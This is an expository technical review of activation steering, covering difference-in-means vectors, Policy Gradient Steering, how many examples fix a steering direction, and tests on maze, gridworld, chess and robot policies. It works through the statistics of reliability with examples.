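# Steering Trained Policies from a Few Demonstrations: Methods and Reliability

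## What it means to steer a trained policy, and how success is measured

Activation steering changes how a trained neural network behaves without retraining it. A network computes many intermediate numbers between its input and its output, and steering edits some of them while the network runs. The weights stay the same, so removing the edit restores the original behaviour. Researchers developed the idea on language models, where they made chatbots more or less likely to refuse a request or agree with the user, and have since applied it to game-playing programs and robots. It is attractive for robotics because data from real robots is slow and expensive to collect, and some steering methods need only a dozen or two recorded runs. Others need only two demonstrations or a single pair of prompts.

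It is harder to tell whether an edit built from so little data is reliable, partly because "reliable" has several meanings, and an edit can be reliable in one sense but not another.

### Policies, layers and activations

A policy is anything that maps observations to actions. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, write it as π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o. For a maze-walking program, the observation might be its current square and the actions its available moves. Language models, including chatbots, are also policies. Their observation is the text so far, and their action is the next token (a word or part of a word).

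The simplest networks compute those probabilities in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers h, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a fixed vector b and replaces every negative result with zero:

h_next = max(0, W h + b)

A layer's activation is the list of numbers it computes for one input. The activation changes with each observation, while W and b stay the same. Language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer, in which every layer adds its result to a running vector that the next layer reads. This vector is usually called the residual stream. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), an early work on the subject, edits the residual stream.

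The simplest edit adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by a number α, the steering strength:

h′ = h + αv

The next layer then computes W(h + αv) + b, which is its old result plus αWv, and sets any negative values to zero. The change passes through the remaining layers to the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking et al., 2025) describes the same process in robot models, where a shift at one layer passes through the later ones and alters the final probabilities over movements. Some methods instead multiply the activation by a conceptor, a matrix that keeps the directions in which the examples vary most and shrinks the others. Other methods add the direction of one feature from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations using a few active features.

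### The difference-in-means vector

The standard recipe for v needs examples that show the target behaviour and examples that do not. One runs the model on all of them, records the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean activation of the positive examples) − (mean activation of the negative examples)

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) named the method contrastive activation addition (CAA) in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, and most papers cite it under that name. They take the difference within each pair of examples and average across pairs, which yields the same vector. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) still uses this formula.

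Suppose a layer's activation has only two numbers. Let the positive examples have activations (4, 1) and (2, 3), and the negative ones (1, 0) and (1, 2). The positive mean is (3, 2) and the negative mean is (1, 1), so their difference is v = (2, 1). The rest of the policy uses the first number as the score for turning left and the second as the score for turning right. It converts the scores to probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their total. A new observation has the activation (1, 2). Without steering, the policy turns left with probability 0.27. At strength 1, the activation becomes (3, 3) and the probability rises to 0.50. At strength 2, they become (5, 4) and 0.73.

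Here the edit has the same effect on the odds for every observation, because the only step after it is a subtraction of scores. Real networks have more layers, which make the effect vary between observations. If a further layer computes the first number minus the second and replaces a negative result with zero, steering at strength 2 raises that layer's output from 0 to 1 for the activation (1, 2). For the activation (1, 4), the difference rises only from −3 to −1, so the layer outputs 0 either way and the edit has no effect. A later layer with a negative weight can even reverse the change. One vector also acts unevenly because CAA adds the same amount whether or not the model already shows the behaviour on that input, which *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) counts among the method's major limitations.

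Steering methods are hard to compare when their edits differ in strength, because one edit may have more effect than another only because it is larger. One remedy is to limit the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This limit, called a KL budget, caps how far steering may move the policy's action probabilities from their original values. In the example, moving the probability from 0.27 to 0.50 gives a divergence of about 0.11, and moving it to 0.73 gives about 0.46. Poupart and colleagues set a budget of 0.1 when they compared several kinds of edit in a small gridworld.

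### Vision-language-action models

Most of the robot policies that researchers have steered are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Such a model starts from a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the web. In the design used in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the vision-language model encodes the scene and the instruction, and a second part, the action expert, turns the encoding into motor commands. An edit can go into either part. Some action experts work by denoising. The one in π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, starts with a block of random numbers that stands for the next stretch of movement and refines it into a usable plan in ten steps, so an edit inside the expert acts ten times for each plan. Other models, such as π0-FAST,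 produce movements token by token, as a language model produces text. Häon and colleagues explain that such models usually represent actions with a small set of rarely used tokens from the vocabulary.

### What "few examples" counts, and what it leaves out

A contrast pair consists of two inputs or responses that differ only in whether they show the target behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues used pairs that contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, so most of what is unrelated to the behaviour cancels when one member's activations are subtracted from the other's. They used hundreds of pairs per behaviour to average out noise. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* used a single pair of prompts, such as "love" and "hate".

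A demonstration is a recorded run that shows the wanted behaviour from start to finish. It includes the right action at every decision, but two demonstrations soon reach different places, and their activations then differ for reasons that have little to do with the choice being steered. Poupart and colleagues fitted an edit to two demonstrations, one successful run along each of two routes.

A labelled rollout carries less information per run. It records one complete attempt by the policy and labels it a success or failure, but the label doesn't show when a failed attempt went wrong. Miao and colleagues collected fifteen rollouts per task. In one of their simulators, a rollout calls the model about ten times, with ten denoising steps per call, so fifteen rollouts yield about 1,500 activation vectors but only fifteen labels. The number of successes also depends on the policy's skill. If it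 succeeds a fifth of the time, fifteen rollouts will contain three successes on average.

None of these counts includes the data used to train the policy to do the task. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SteerAct*, steer with 24 labelled rollouts per task, but they first fine-tuned their simulated policies on 500 successful demonstrations of each task, and their physical robot on 30. Häon and colleagues needed no examples to build their edit, because they picked internal units by the words associated with them. But before steering a physical arm to carry a toy higher or faster, they fine-tuned the model on 75 episodes of one task and 120 of the other. They deliberately varied the height or speed across those episodes, so the steering brought out variation that was already in the training data.

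Häon and colleagues avoided sparse autoencoders because training one takes large amounts of data, which robotics rarely has. Zhou and colleagues trained theirs on activations pooled from 24 rollouts on each of several tasks, so someone with 24 rollouts of a single task would have less to train on than they did.

Someone then has to choose the layer and the strength of the edit, and finding the best strength takes trials. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for π0.5 on two sets of simulated tasks, using a vector that came from reinforcement learning rather than from a few examples. On LIBERO Goal, success rose from 82.8% without steering to 88.2% at strength 0.5, then fell to 73.2% at strength 2. On LIBERO Object, strength 2 was the best of the four values tested. The full grid of layers, strengths and other settings that Miao and colleagues describe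 has 240 combinations for one task. The fifteen stored rollouts can't be used to evaluate any of them, because they come from the unsteered policy. At fifteen new runs per combination, testing the whole grid would take 3,600 runs. A shortcut based on the geometry of the activations cut the list to between 7 and 18 combinations, which would still take 105 to 270 runs, far more than the fifteen stored rollouts.

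Choosing settings on the test data can also inflate results. Panickssery and colleagues chose their layer by its effect on the held-out test questions, though the inflation for that layer is probably small, because neighbouring layers did about as well and the same few layers suited every behaviour. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* follows the stricter practice of fixing direction, layer, position and strength before any test.

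### Three meanings of reliability

Let u be the amount of target behaviour the unsteered model shows on a test input, and s the amount the steered model shows on the same input. The amount may be the probability of an answer, or 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failed one.

Most papers report the average gain, which is the mean of s − u over all test inputs. It is meaningful only if the unsteered baseline is the same frozen model on the same test cases. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) used a different design in its trials with a real navigation robot. The unsteered policy ran first, and an operator switched the edit on only after a failure. Success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%, but every unsteered success stayed in the count, so the figure could not have fallen. The trials therefore show that the edit rescues some failures, but not whether it causes failures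 where the unsteered policy would have succeeded. A good test also runs random vectors of the same length, as *What Does Activation Steering Control?* does, to separate the effect of the chosen direction from the effect of disturbing the model at all. It also needs enough runs. At a true success rate of 50%, an estimate from thirty rollouts has a standard error of 9 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 13 points.

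The share of inputs moved the right way is the fraction for which s exceeds u. It can be low while the average gain is high. If four inputs in ten gain 0.5 each and six lose 0.1 each, the average gain is 0.14, although the edit moved most inputs the wrong way. Inputs moved the wrong way are called anti-steerable. The share can also be high while the average falls. If nine inputs gain 0.02 each and one loses 0.5, the average loss is about 0.03. An average over several tasks can likewise hide a failure on one of them. When Miao and colleagues tested a difference-in-means vector on 26 simulated tasks, mean success rose from 58% to 68%, but success on an assembly task fell from 27% to zero, even at the best setting they tried. Panickssery and colleagues tested vectors for seven behaviours. In the larger of their two models, adding the vector for a behaviour raised its average score in six cases,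 but the score for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, fell from 0.63 to 0.60.

This share is hard to measure for robots. Each round of denoising starts from random noise, so the same scene may end in success on one attempt and failure on the next, even without steering. One would have to run every scene many times, with and without steering, to tell whether steering raised or lowered its success rate. With a language model, one can read the probability of an answer from a single pass.

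Stability is how consistent the results are when someone draws a few new examples, fits the edit again and repeats the test. The two-number layer shows why it should be measured separately. In the simple policy, the odds of turning left depend on the first number minus the second. If the researcher had used only the pair (4, 1) and (1, 0), the vector would have been (3, 1), and each unit of strength would have raised that difference by 2, which helps on every input. With only the pair (2, 3) and (1, 2), the vector would have been (1, 1), which doesn't change the odds. Stability alone doesn't show that an edit works, since a vector averaged over thousands of examples will come out nearly the same each time and may still push most inputs the wrong way.

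More test rollouts do not show how much the results depend on which rollouts were used for fitting. Miao and colleagues collected their fifteen fitting rollouts only once for each combination of model and task, so thirty test rollouts, or even three hundred, measure only how well that one set worked. Poupart and colleagues come closer to measuring stability. They repeated the fit in their gridworld with different random seeds and reported a mean probability of 0.80 for the preferred route, with a standard deviation of 0.04.

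## How precisely a few examples fix a steering direction

Difference-in-means vectors fitted to two separate sets of ten contrast pairs would differ somewhat. The size of the gap depends on the number of pairs, how much the activation difference varies from pair to pair, and the number of dimensions in an activation.

### The steering vector as an estimate

The true difference, m, is the average activation difference over every contrast pair that someone could have written. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves that m is the best single vector in the sense that it has the smallest expected squared distance to the difference of a randomly chosen pair. Nobody can compute m exactly, but the vector v computed from n pairs estimates it, much as the mean height of ten people estimates the mean height in their country.

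The difference from any one pair equals m plus noise, which is whatever is peculiar to that pair's wording or topic. Suppose the noise has standard deviation s in each of the d numbers that make up an activation. Averaging n independent pairs divides the variance by n. That leaves a variance of s²/n in each number, and the squared length of the whole noise vector is about d s²/n. In a space of many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. So m and the remaining noise form the two short sides of a right triangle, and v is the long side. The cosine of the angle between v and m is then

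cosine ≈ |m| / √(|m|² + d s² / n)

where |m| is the length of m. A cosine of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means that they are at right angles.

If |m| = 10, d = 1,000 and s = 1, the noise from one pair has a squared length of about 1,000, compared with 100 for m, and the cosine between the estimated vector and m is 0.30. Ten pairs reduce the squared noise to 100 and raise the cosine to 0.71. A hundred pairs reduce it to 10 and raise the cosine to 0.95. If two researchers each use their own pairs, their vectors will agree less with each other than with m, because both contain noise. The cosine between their vectors is about the square of the cosine with m.

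| Pairs | Cosine with m | Cosine between two separate fits | Length of v | Length of the noise in v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 33.2 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 10.5 | 3.2 |

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, that their noise averages to zero, and that the noise is equally large in every dimension and uncorrelated between dimensions. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Replacing d s² with the total variance accounts for this, and the formula then still predicts the typical cosine fairly well. But if most of the noise lies along a few directions, the cosine depends heavily on which pairs the researcher drew, and a single fit can be far from the typical value.

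An edit can work even when the cosine is low. At strength 1, a vector from a single pair moves the activation by about 10 in the direction of m, just as a vector from a hundred pairs does. It also moves the activation by 31.6 in directions unrelated to the behaviour, but the later layers may hardly react to those. This may be why a single pair of prompts such as "love" and "hate" is sometimes enough.

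### Why the time steps of a rollout don't count separately

The n in the formula counts independent samples, but the time steps of one rollout are not independent. They share the objects' starting positions, the camera view and the consequences of any early mistake. In a denoising policy, the ten denoising steps within one call also share the same image. Anything specific to a rollout therefore appears in all its activations, and averaging over more of its steps doesn't remove it.

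Statisticians handle such data by computing an effective sample size. For N rollouts with T activation vectors each, it is

N T / (1 + (T − 1) ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variance that lies between rollouts rather than within them. For Miao and colleagues' fifteen rollouts, T is about 100. If ρ were 0, all 1,500 vectors would count. At ρ = 0.1 the effective number is about 138, and at ρ = 0.5 it is about 30. For anything that stays fixed throughout a run, such as where an object started or whether the run succeeded, ρ is 1 and the effective number is fifteen.

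Even fifteen overstates the effective sample size for a vector that contrasts successes with failures, because the smaller group contributes most of the noise. Three successes and twelve failures give a vector about as precise as one from five independent pairs. With the numbers from the worked example, its cosine with m would be 0.57, compared with 0.65 for a split of seven and eight. Two demonstrations, one of each route through a maze, make a single pair.

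### How fast the vector settles in a language model

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how quickly steering vectors stabilise as more example pairs are used. He used the chatbot Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour or attitude. For each behaviour, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, drawing 25 subsets of each size. For most behaviours, the average cosine similarity to the reference exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150.

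The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, and this overlap raises the cosine. If the pairs differed only by noise, the direction from 150 of them would still have a cosine of about 0.55 with the direction from all 500. The measured values are far above that, so for most of these behaviours the pairs share a direction. With the numbers from the worked example, the overlap adds only about 0.02 to the cosine at 100 or 150 pairs.

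Some behaviours needed many more pairs than others. When Braun repeated the test with subsets of 10 to 100 pairs, the vectors generally settled with fewer pairs for behaviours that are easier to steer. He also divided the length of a typical single-pair difference by the length of the averaged vector. This ratio would be close to 1 if all pairs pointed the same way, and it rises when they disagree, because the differences partly cancel and shorten the average. It was near 2 for the behaviours easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest.

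Squaring one of these ratios and subtracting 1 gives roughly the d s² / |m|² in the formula, which is the amount of noise per pair relative to the true difference. This is 3 for an easy behaviour with a ratio of 2, and 15 for a hard one with a ratio of 4. Ten pairs would then produce a cosine of 0.88 for the easy behaviour and 0.63 for the hard one. To reach 0.95, the easy behaviour needs about 28 pairs and the hard one about 139, which fits Braun's estimate that about 150 pairs are enough for most behaviours. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that vectors from 5 to 30 pairs vary widely, while those from 200 to 500 pairs agree with a cosine above 0.99. Some of that agreement comes from overlap, since two random sets of 500 from a dataset of 1,000 share about 250 pairs.

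The wording of the prompts can matter as much as their number. In the usual format, the researcher records the activation at the final answer, the only place where the two prompts in a pair differ. Braun also tried prompts without an answer. The positive prompt began with an instruction to show the behaviour, and the negative prompt with an instruction to show the opposite. He recorded the activation at the end of each prompt. Some versions added five worked examples. With an instruction and no answer, vectors from ten pairs reached an agreement above 0.95 for most behaviours. Adding the answer back generally slowed convergence.

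The difference was largest for the behaviours that are hardest to steer. In Braun's table of convergence by prompt type, the behaviour ranked 34th of 36 had an average agreement of 0.19 (standard deviation 0.65) with the usual format and 0.99 (standard deviation 0.01) with an instruction and no answer.

Braun attributes this to instructions and worked examples evoking the behaviour more strongly, so that the differences between positive and negative prompts line up. Two features of the prompts probably contribute. First, each behaviour has one instruction for it and one against it, so every pair includes the same contrast. Second, in the usual format, the answer that matches the behaviour may be "A" for one question and "B" for the next, so the difference between the letters changes sign across pairs and cancels only when the letters balance. If each letter is equally likely, ten pairs split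 evenly only about a quarter of the time. The standard deviation of 0.65 is what one would expect if a strong component changed sign from draw to draw, whereas noise spread evenly over thousands of dimensions would give nearly the same cosine every time.

Close agreement among ten instructed pairs may therefore reflect the shared instructions as much as the behaviour. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes some methods that reduce noise by discarding inconsistent pairs before averaging, and others that limit the influence of unusually large differences. Discarding inconsistent pairs automatically raises agreement among the rest, so high agreement afterwards is weak evidence that the estimate is precise.

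### What more pairs do for the steered output

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested whether larger sets of examples improve what the steered model writes. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to imitations of public figures, and used GPT-4.1 to score the answers. In one experiment they varied the number of examples and tried steering strengths from 1 to 10. Vectors from small sets worked best at low strengths. With larger sets, the behaviour kept increasing as they raised the strength, and text quality collapsed only at higher strengths. They conclude that about ten examples are enough to capture the direction, while a hundred or more reduce the noise and allow stronger steering.

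The worked example shows how this could happen. At strength 2, a vector from ten pairs and a vector from a hundred both add 20 in the direction of m, but the first also adds 20 of noise and the second only about 6. If noise is what ruins the text, the larger set allows about three times the strength. Bas and Novak also found that the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank as they added more examples. The same happens in the worked example, where the length of v falls from 33.2 at one pair to 10.5 at a hundred.

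Their evidence is limited, however. They plot the relation between data size and strength for only one behaviour, a vegan persona. Their standard set of 200 examples per behaviour also pairs each of ten prompts, five positive and five negative, with 20 questions. The set therefore contains only five independent samples of positive prompt wording and five of negative, and adding questions would not increase that number.

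Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, plotted the same relation for a different behaviour, how expert a written explanation sounds. VSPO is a training method in which a language model learns from its own steered answers, so the method needs a good vector at the start. They collected correct answers from a small model, Qwen3-4B, and had Claude rewrite each one in an expert style and an elementary style. They averaged the differences in Qwen3-4B's activations between the two versions.

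The expertise score rose quickly with the first pairs and then began to level off, after 100 to 150 pairs according to the plot's caption but after 20 to 50 according to the paper's text. A gradual curve could support either reading. In the worked example, the cosine rises from 0.71 at 10 pairs to 0.91 at 50, and then only to 0.95 at 100 and 0.97 at 150.

Zhang and colleagues used 200 pairs per behaviour in their main experiments. Their pairs were probably cleaner than most, because they kept a pair only if both versions reached the correct answer and a language model gave the two versions clearly different expertise scores. Someone with unfiltered pairs might need more to fix the direction as precisely.

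### A precise direction may not control the behaviour

More pairs bring v closer to m, but adding m may not change what the policy does. The value of m also depends on how the researcher builds the contrast. Braun and colleagues fitted vectors for the same behaviours with seven kinds of prompt, using 250 pairs each. The cosines between vectors from different kinds of prompt ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so two well-estimated vectors for one behaviour can be almost perpendicular. Each kind still had a positive average effect, and none clearly did better than the others.

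The prompts with instructions had no clear advantage in steering, even though their vectors settle after ten pairs. But the comparison used 250 pairs, by which point most vectors from the usual format have settled too. It therefore doesn't show whether instructions help someone who has only ten pairs, when faster convergence would matter most. The test questions also all used the usual format, which Braun notes may favour vectors fitted to prompts of the same kind.

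A large contrast between positive and negative examples doesn't guarantee good steering either. Across their 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.05) between how far apart the examples were and how well steering worked, although Braun found that steering worked better where the individual differences agreed in direction. In a robot or a maze-walking program, the contrast can disappear at the point of decision, because two demonstrations that reach a fork with the same observation produce the same activations there.

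If m points slightly the wrong way, more pairs make the result worse. Suppose the behaviour depends on only one direction in the activations, and m has a cosine of −0.1 with that direction. In the worked example, m then has a component of −1 along it, and the noise from one pair has a standard deviation of 1 along it. If the noise is normally distributed, a vector from one pair pushes the behaviour the wrong way about 84% of the time, and a vector from ten pairs does so 99.9% of the time.

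## Controlled tests in mazes, a gridworld, chess and football

Researchers can check how a steering vector affects every decision a small game-playing policy makes. In a maze, they can run the policy from every square and compare the action probabilities with and without the vector.

### A vector from two pictures of one maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that moves a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. The network receives a picture of the whole maze and has no memory of earlier moves. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes reached it and sometimes headed towards the top right instead. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner split at a fork, the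 mouse reached the cheese 71% of the time.

They built a "cheese vector" from two pictures of the same maze, one with the cheese and one without, both with the mouse on its starting square. For each picture they recorded the 32,768 activations of a layer about halfway through the network, and they subtracted the second set from the first. This is difference-in-means steering with a single contrast pair. They subtracted the vector at every position of the mouse in that maze. On the starting square this restores the activations of the maze without cheese, but on other squares the activations differ and the result isn't guaranteed. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03.

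Adding the cheese vector, however, did not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese. The researchers made a second vector by opening a path to a higher square in the top-right corner and subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the modified one. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

Mini and colleagues found evidence that subtracting the cheese vector makes the policy act as if there were no cheese at a particular location. In some mazes, the steered policy behaved almost exactly like the unsteered policy with the cheese removed. The vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This would explain why adding the vector does nothing, since the network already detects the cheese. If the vector instead measured how strongly cheese attracts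 the policy, adding it should also have had an effect. But in some cases the steered policy did not behave as it would without cheese, and the explanation doesn't cover why the top-right vector works only when added. Turner, who supervised the project, wrote in a follow-up post that he did not know the reason.

The effect depends on the direction of the vector. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the post that preceded the paper, replaced the vector with random numbers of similar size, and the policy became incoherent instead of ignoring the cheese.

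Turner also varied the strength of the top-right vector. In one maze, half strength had a minor effect and full strength a large one. Five times full strength changed little more, and at twenty times the policy broke down. A vector from one maze often worked in another, but one from a small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. He then tried the cheese vector on the other networks in the same family, which differed in how widely the cheese was spread during training. It worked on every network that took detours to reach cheese, although he judged this by eye from a few mazes. He also reports that earlier attempts to find other vectors for the original network had failed, so the two that worked are not a fair sample of what one can steer.

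Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse without a vector. At the layer they edited, the activations form 128 maps of the maze, called channels, and eleven of these have high values where the cheese is. They set a single activation in one channel to 5.5, a value they tuned by hand on one maze. The mouse then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze, but did so less reliably the farther that part was from the path to the top-right corner.

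They scored this edit by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to each target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the score averaged 0.65 when they edited one channel and 0.70 when they edited all eleven. Moving the cheese gave a higher score than either. The score is a per-step average, so 0.65 over a ten-step path means about a 1% chance of walking straight to the target, although the mouse may still arrive after a detour.

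Not every network has channels like these. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, examined a smaller network that collects three coloured keys and a gem. The same channels responded to all four targets, and their activations differed mainly in strength from one target to another. Steering towards or away from a target using the method of Mini and colleagues was much less effective than adding one constant to every activation in a layer. In a maze with all four targets within reach, the unsteered network collected the blue key in 93% of runs, and with a constant of 4.8 it collected the green key in 94%. But it was hard to predict which constant would lead to which target, so finding one required trying many values.

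### How Policy Gradient Steering builds its vector

The cheese vector requires two observations that differ in the thing to be steered, and often no such pair exists. For example, if a policy can reach its goal by two routes and someone wants it to prefer one, nothing in the picture of the maze corresponds to that preference. The routes differ in the actions the policy takes. Poupart and colleagues designed Policy Gradient Steering (PGS) for this case.

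PGS starts from a few recorded runs and a reward that scores the wanted behaviour. For each step t of each run, it computes the return G_t, which is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The steering vector is then

v = average over all steps of (G_t − c) ∇ log π(a_t | o_t)

Here a_t is the recorded action, o_t is the observation, and c is a baseline such as the average return. The symbol ∇ is the gradient with respect to the activation h, the direction in which a small change to h would most quickly raise the log probability of a_t. Actions followed by high returns shift the vector towards making them more likely, and those followed by low returns shift it the other way.

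The formula comes from REINFORCE, a 1992 reinforcement-learning method that takes the gradient with respect to the weights instead. If the recordings come from a different policy, PGS also multiplies each term by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for that action. This only partly corrects for the difference, because the other policy also reaches different situations.

The two-number policy from the first section illustrates the calculation. At a fork, its activation is (1, 2), and it turns left with probability 0.27. Suppose it turns left in one run and earns a reward of 1, and turns right in another and earns −1. The gradient is (0.73, −0.73) for turning left and (−0.27, 0.27) for turning right. Multiplying each gradient by its reward and averaging the results gives v = (0.5, −0.5), which raises the score for left and lowers the score for right.

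The strength can come from a KL budget. Poupart and colleagues use the Fisher matrix F, which is the average of the gradient multiplied by its own transpose, over the observations and the policy's actions. The number vᵀFv measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to a step along v. For small steps, the KL divergence is about ½α²vᵀFv, so a budget of ε requires

α = √(2ε / vᵀFv)

In the example, vᵀFv is about 0.20, so a budget of 0.1 gives a strength of about 1. This again moves the probability of turning left to 0.50, and the actual divergence is 0.11. With a budget of 0.4, the actual divergence is almost 0.5, because the approximation gets worse as the steps grow.

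PGS is closer to fine-tuning than the cheese vector is. Adding a constant to one layer's activations has the same effect as adding a constant to the next layer's bias vector b, which is part of what fine-tuning changes. PGS in effect takes one training step on a small part of the network, then stores the result separately so that someone can scale or remove it.

### One demonstration per route

Poupart and colleagues tested PGS in a gridworld where a small policy starts in the middle of the left side and must reach the middle of the right side. It can go over the top or along the bottom, and both routes take four moves. They trained the policy only to reach the goal. Then they gave each steering method two demonstrations, one successful run along each route, and tried to make the policy prefer the top. They also tested steering towards the bottom.

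Besides difference-in-means, the comparison included two earlier steering methods. The conceptor edit of Miao and colleagues keeps directions typical of the positive runs and shrinks those typical of the negative ones. K-Steer trains a classifier to tell positive activations from negative ones and moves the activation along the classifier's gradient. The fine-tuning baseline took three training steps on the same data. The results are means and standard deviations over five fits.

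| Method | Probability of top route when steering towards it | Probability of bottom route when steering towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.43 ± 0.06 | 0.57 ± 0.06 |
| Random vector | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.57 ± 0.08 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.40 ± 0.07 | 0.55 ± 0.05 |
| Conceptors | 0.49 ± 0.02 | 0.51 ± 0.02 |
| K-Steer | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.59 ± 0.08 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.78 ± 0.15 | 0.86 ± 0.11 |
| PGS | 0.82 ± 0.07 | 0.83 ± 0.08 |

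PGS and fine-tuning both changed the route, and none of the contrastive methods changed it much more than a random vector did. PGS did better at steering towards the top and fine-tuning at steering towards the bottom, but with five fits each, neither gap exceeded its standard error. PGS's results varied less from fit to fit, especially when steering towards the top.

Besides the two demonstrations, Poupart and colleagues used separate validation runs to choose each method's strength. They used the Fisher formula in a different comparison, where every edit had a KL budget of 0.1. In that comparison, fine-tuning reached 0.83 towards the top and PGS reached 0.80. ReFT, which learns a small edit to the activations, reached 0.77, and LoRA, which learns a compact change to the weights, reached 0.75. PGS stored 32 numbers, while full fine-tuning stored 484.

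Extra data helped fine-tuning more than it helped PGS. With twenty rollouts sampled from the unsteered policy instead of the two demonstrations, fine-tuning rose to 0.86 towards the top and 0.92 towards the bottom, while PGS stayed at 0.82 and 0.83. Difference-in-means was still below the unsteered policy in both directions, at 0.41 and 0.52.

The conceptor results were identical in both experiments, including the chosen strength, the path length and every standard deviation. This would happen if the edit ignored the examples, for instance by shrinking every activation by the same factor, or if someone copied the results by mistake. In either case, the comparison can't show whether conceptors benefit from more data.

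In another test, Poupart and colleagues varied the number of sampled rollouts from 4 to 64. Under PGS, the probability of the top route was 0.78 with 4 rollouts, 0.71 with 8, 0.86 with 16 and 20, 0.72 with 32, and 0.85 with 64. The dips at 8 and 32 are too large to come from the spread between fits alone. They may come from the choice of strength rather than a worse direction. When the researchers varied the learning rate, PGS reached 0.86 in the runs where validation had picked a strength of 0.5, but only about 0.7 where it had picked 0.3.

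Poupart and colleagues edited two layers with PGS but only one with the contrastive methods. The extra layer can't explain much of the gap, because PGS reached 0.81 when they restricted it to the layer the other methods used.

They also published the action probabilities for every square. At the start, the two-demonstration vector raised the probability of moving up from 0.42 to 0.73 and lowered that of moving down from 0.54 to 0.19. It changed little on most other squares, but in the top-right corner, where the policy has to turn down towards the goal, the probability of moving down fell from 0.93 to 0.75 and that of pushing up against the wall rose from 0.05 to 0.19. Because the vector is constant, it favours moving up even in this corner, where that is a mistake. This probably accounts for much of the small increase in average path length, from 4.36 to 4.51 moves.

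### Why the contrast vanishes at the fork

Both demonstrations start at the fork with the same observation. The policy has no memory, so both also have the same activation h there, and the contrast between them is

h − h = 0

No choice of layer or strength can turn this into a useful vector. Adding more demonstrations doesn't help either, because every run has the same activation at that square.

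The difference-in-means vector was not zero, because it averaged over all the steps of each run, and the runs pass through different squares after the first move. The vector therefore contrasts the top row with the bottom row. The unsteered policy moves right and then down on the top row, and right and then up on the bottom row. If adding the vector makes the policy act at the fork as it does on the top row, the policy will favour moving down, which leads to the wrong route. The results weakly support this, as difference-in-means ended slightly below the unsteered policy in both directions, with two demonstrations and with twenty rollouts, although each gap is smaller than one standard deviation.

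PGS avoids the problem because its gradient depends on the action as well as the activation. In the two-number example, both runs have the activation (1, 2) at the fork, but the gradients for left and right point in opposite directions.

The cheese vector also avoids this problem, even though the maze network has no memory either, because the two pictures used to compute it differ before the mouse makes any choice. Researchers can create the same kind of difference in language models by putting opposite instructions into the two prompts. Robot rollouts rarely pass through exactly the same camera image twice, so the gridworld result does not by itself show that conceptors fail on robots.

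### Chess puzzles

Poupart and colleagues next steered Maia, a family of chess networks that predict which move a human player of a given rating would make. They tested whether separately fitted edits still work when combined. They used puzzles with three tactical themes: forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and pins and skewers, where a piece attacks two others along a line. For each theme, they fitted a vector to 40 puzzles with a KL budget of 0.1, using a reward of 1 for the correct move and 0 for any other.

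The researchers measured the gain in the log probability of the correct move on new chess puzzles. For the network trained on players rated 1500, PGS gained 0.403 on average with each vector applied alone, which multiplies the typical probability of the correct move by about 1.5. With the same KL budget, fine-tuning gained 0.382, and ReFT and LoRA each gained 0.378. The methods ranked differently in the same test on networks trained on players rated 1100 and 1900.

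| Method | Numbers stored | Gain, Maia-1100 | Gain, Maia-1500 | Gain, Maia-1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGS | 1,152 | 0.425 | 0.403 | 0.418 |
| ReFT | 9,288 | 0.449 | 0.378 | 0.428 |
| LoRA | 46,080 | 0.445 | 0.378 | 0.414 |
| Fine-tuning | 663,552 | 0.444 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

PGS came last on the weakest network, first on the middle one and second on the strongest, so Poupart and colleagues claim no fixed ranking. Its consistent advantage across the three networks is size, as it stores less than 1/500 as many numbers as fine-tuning.

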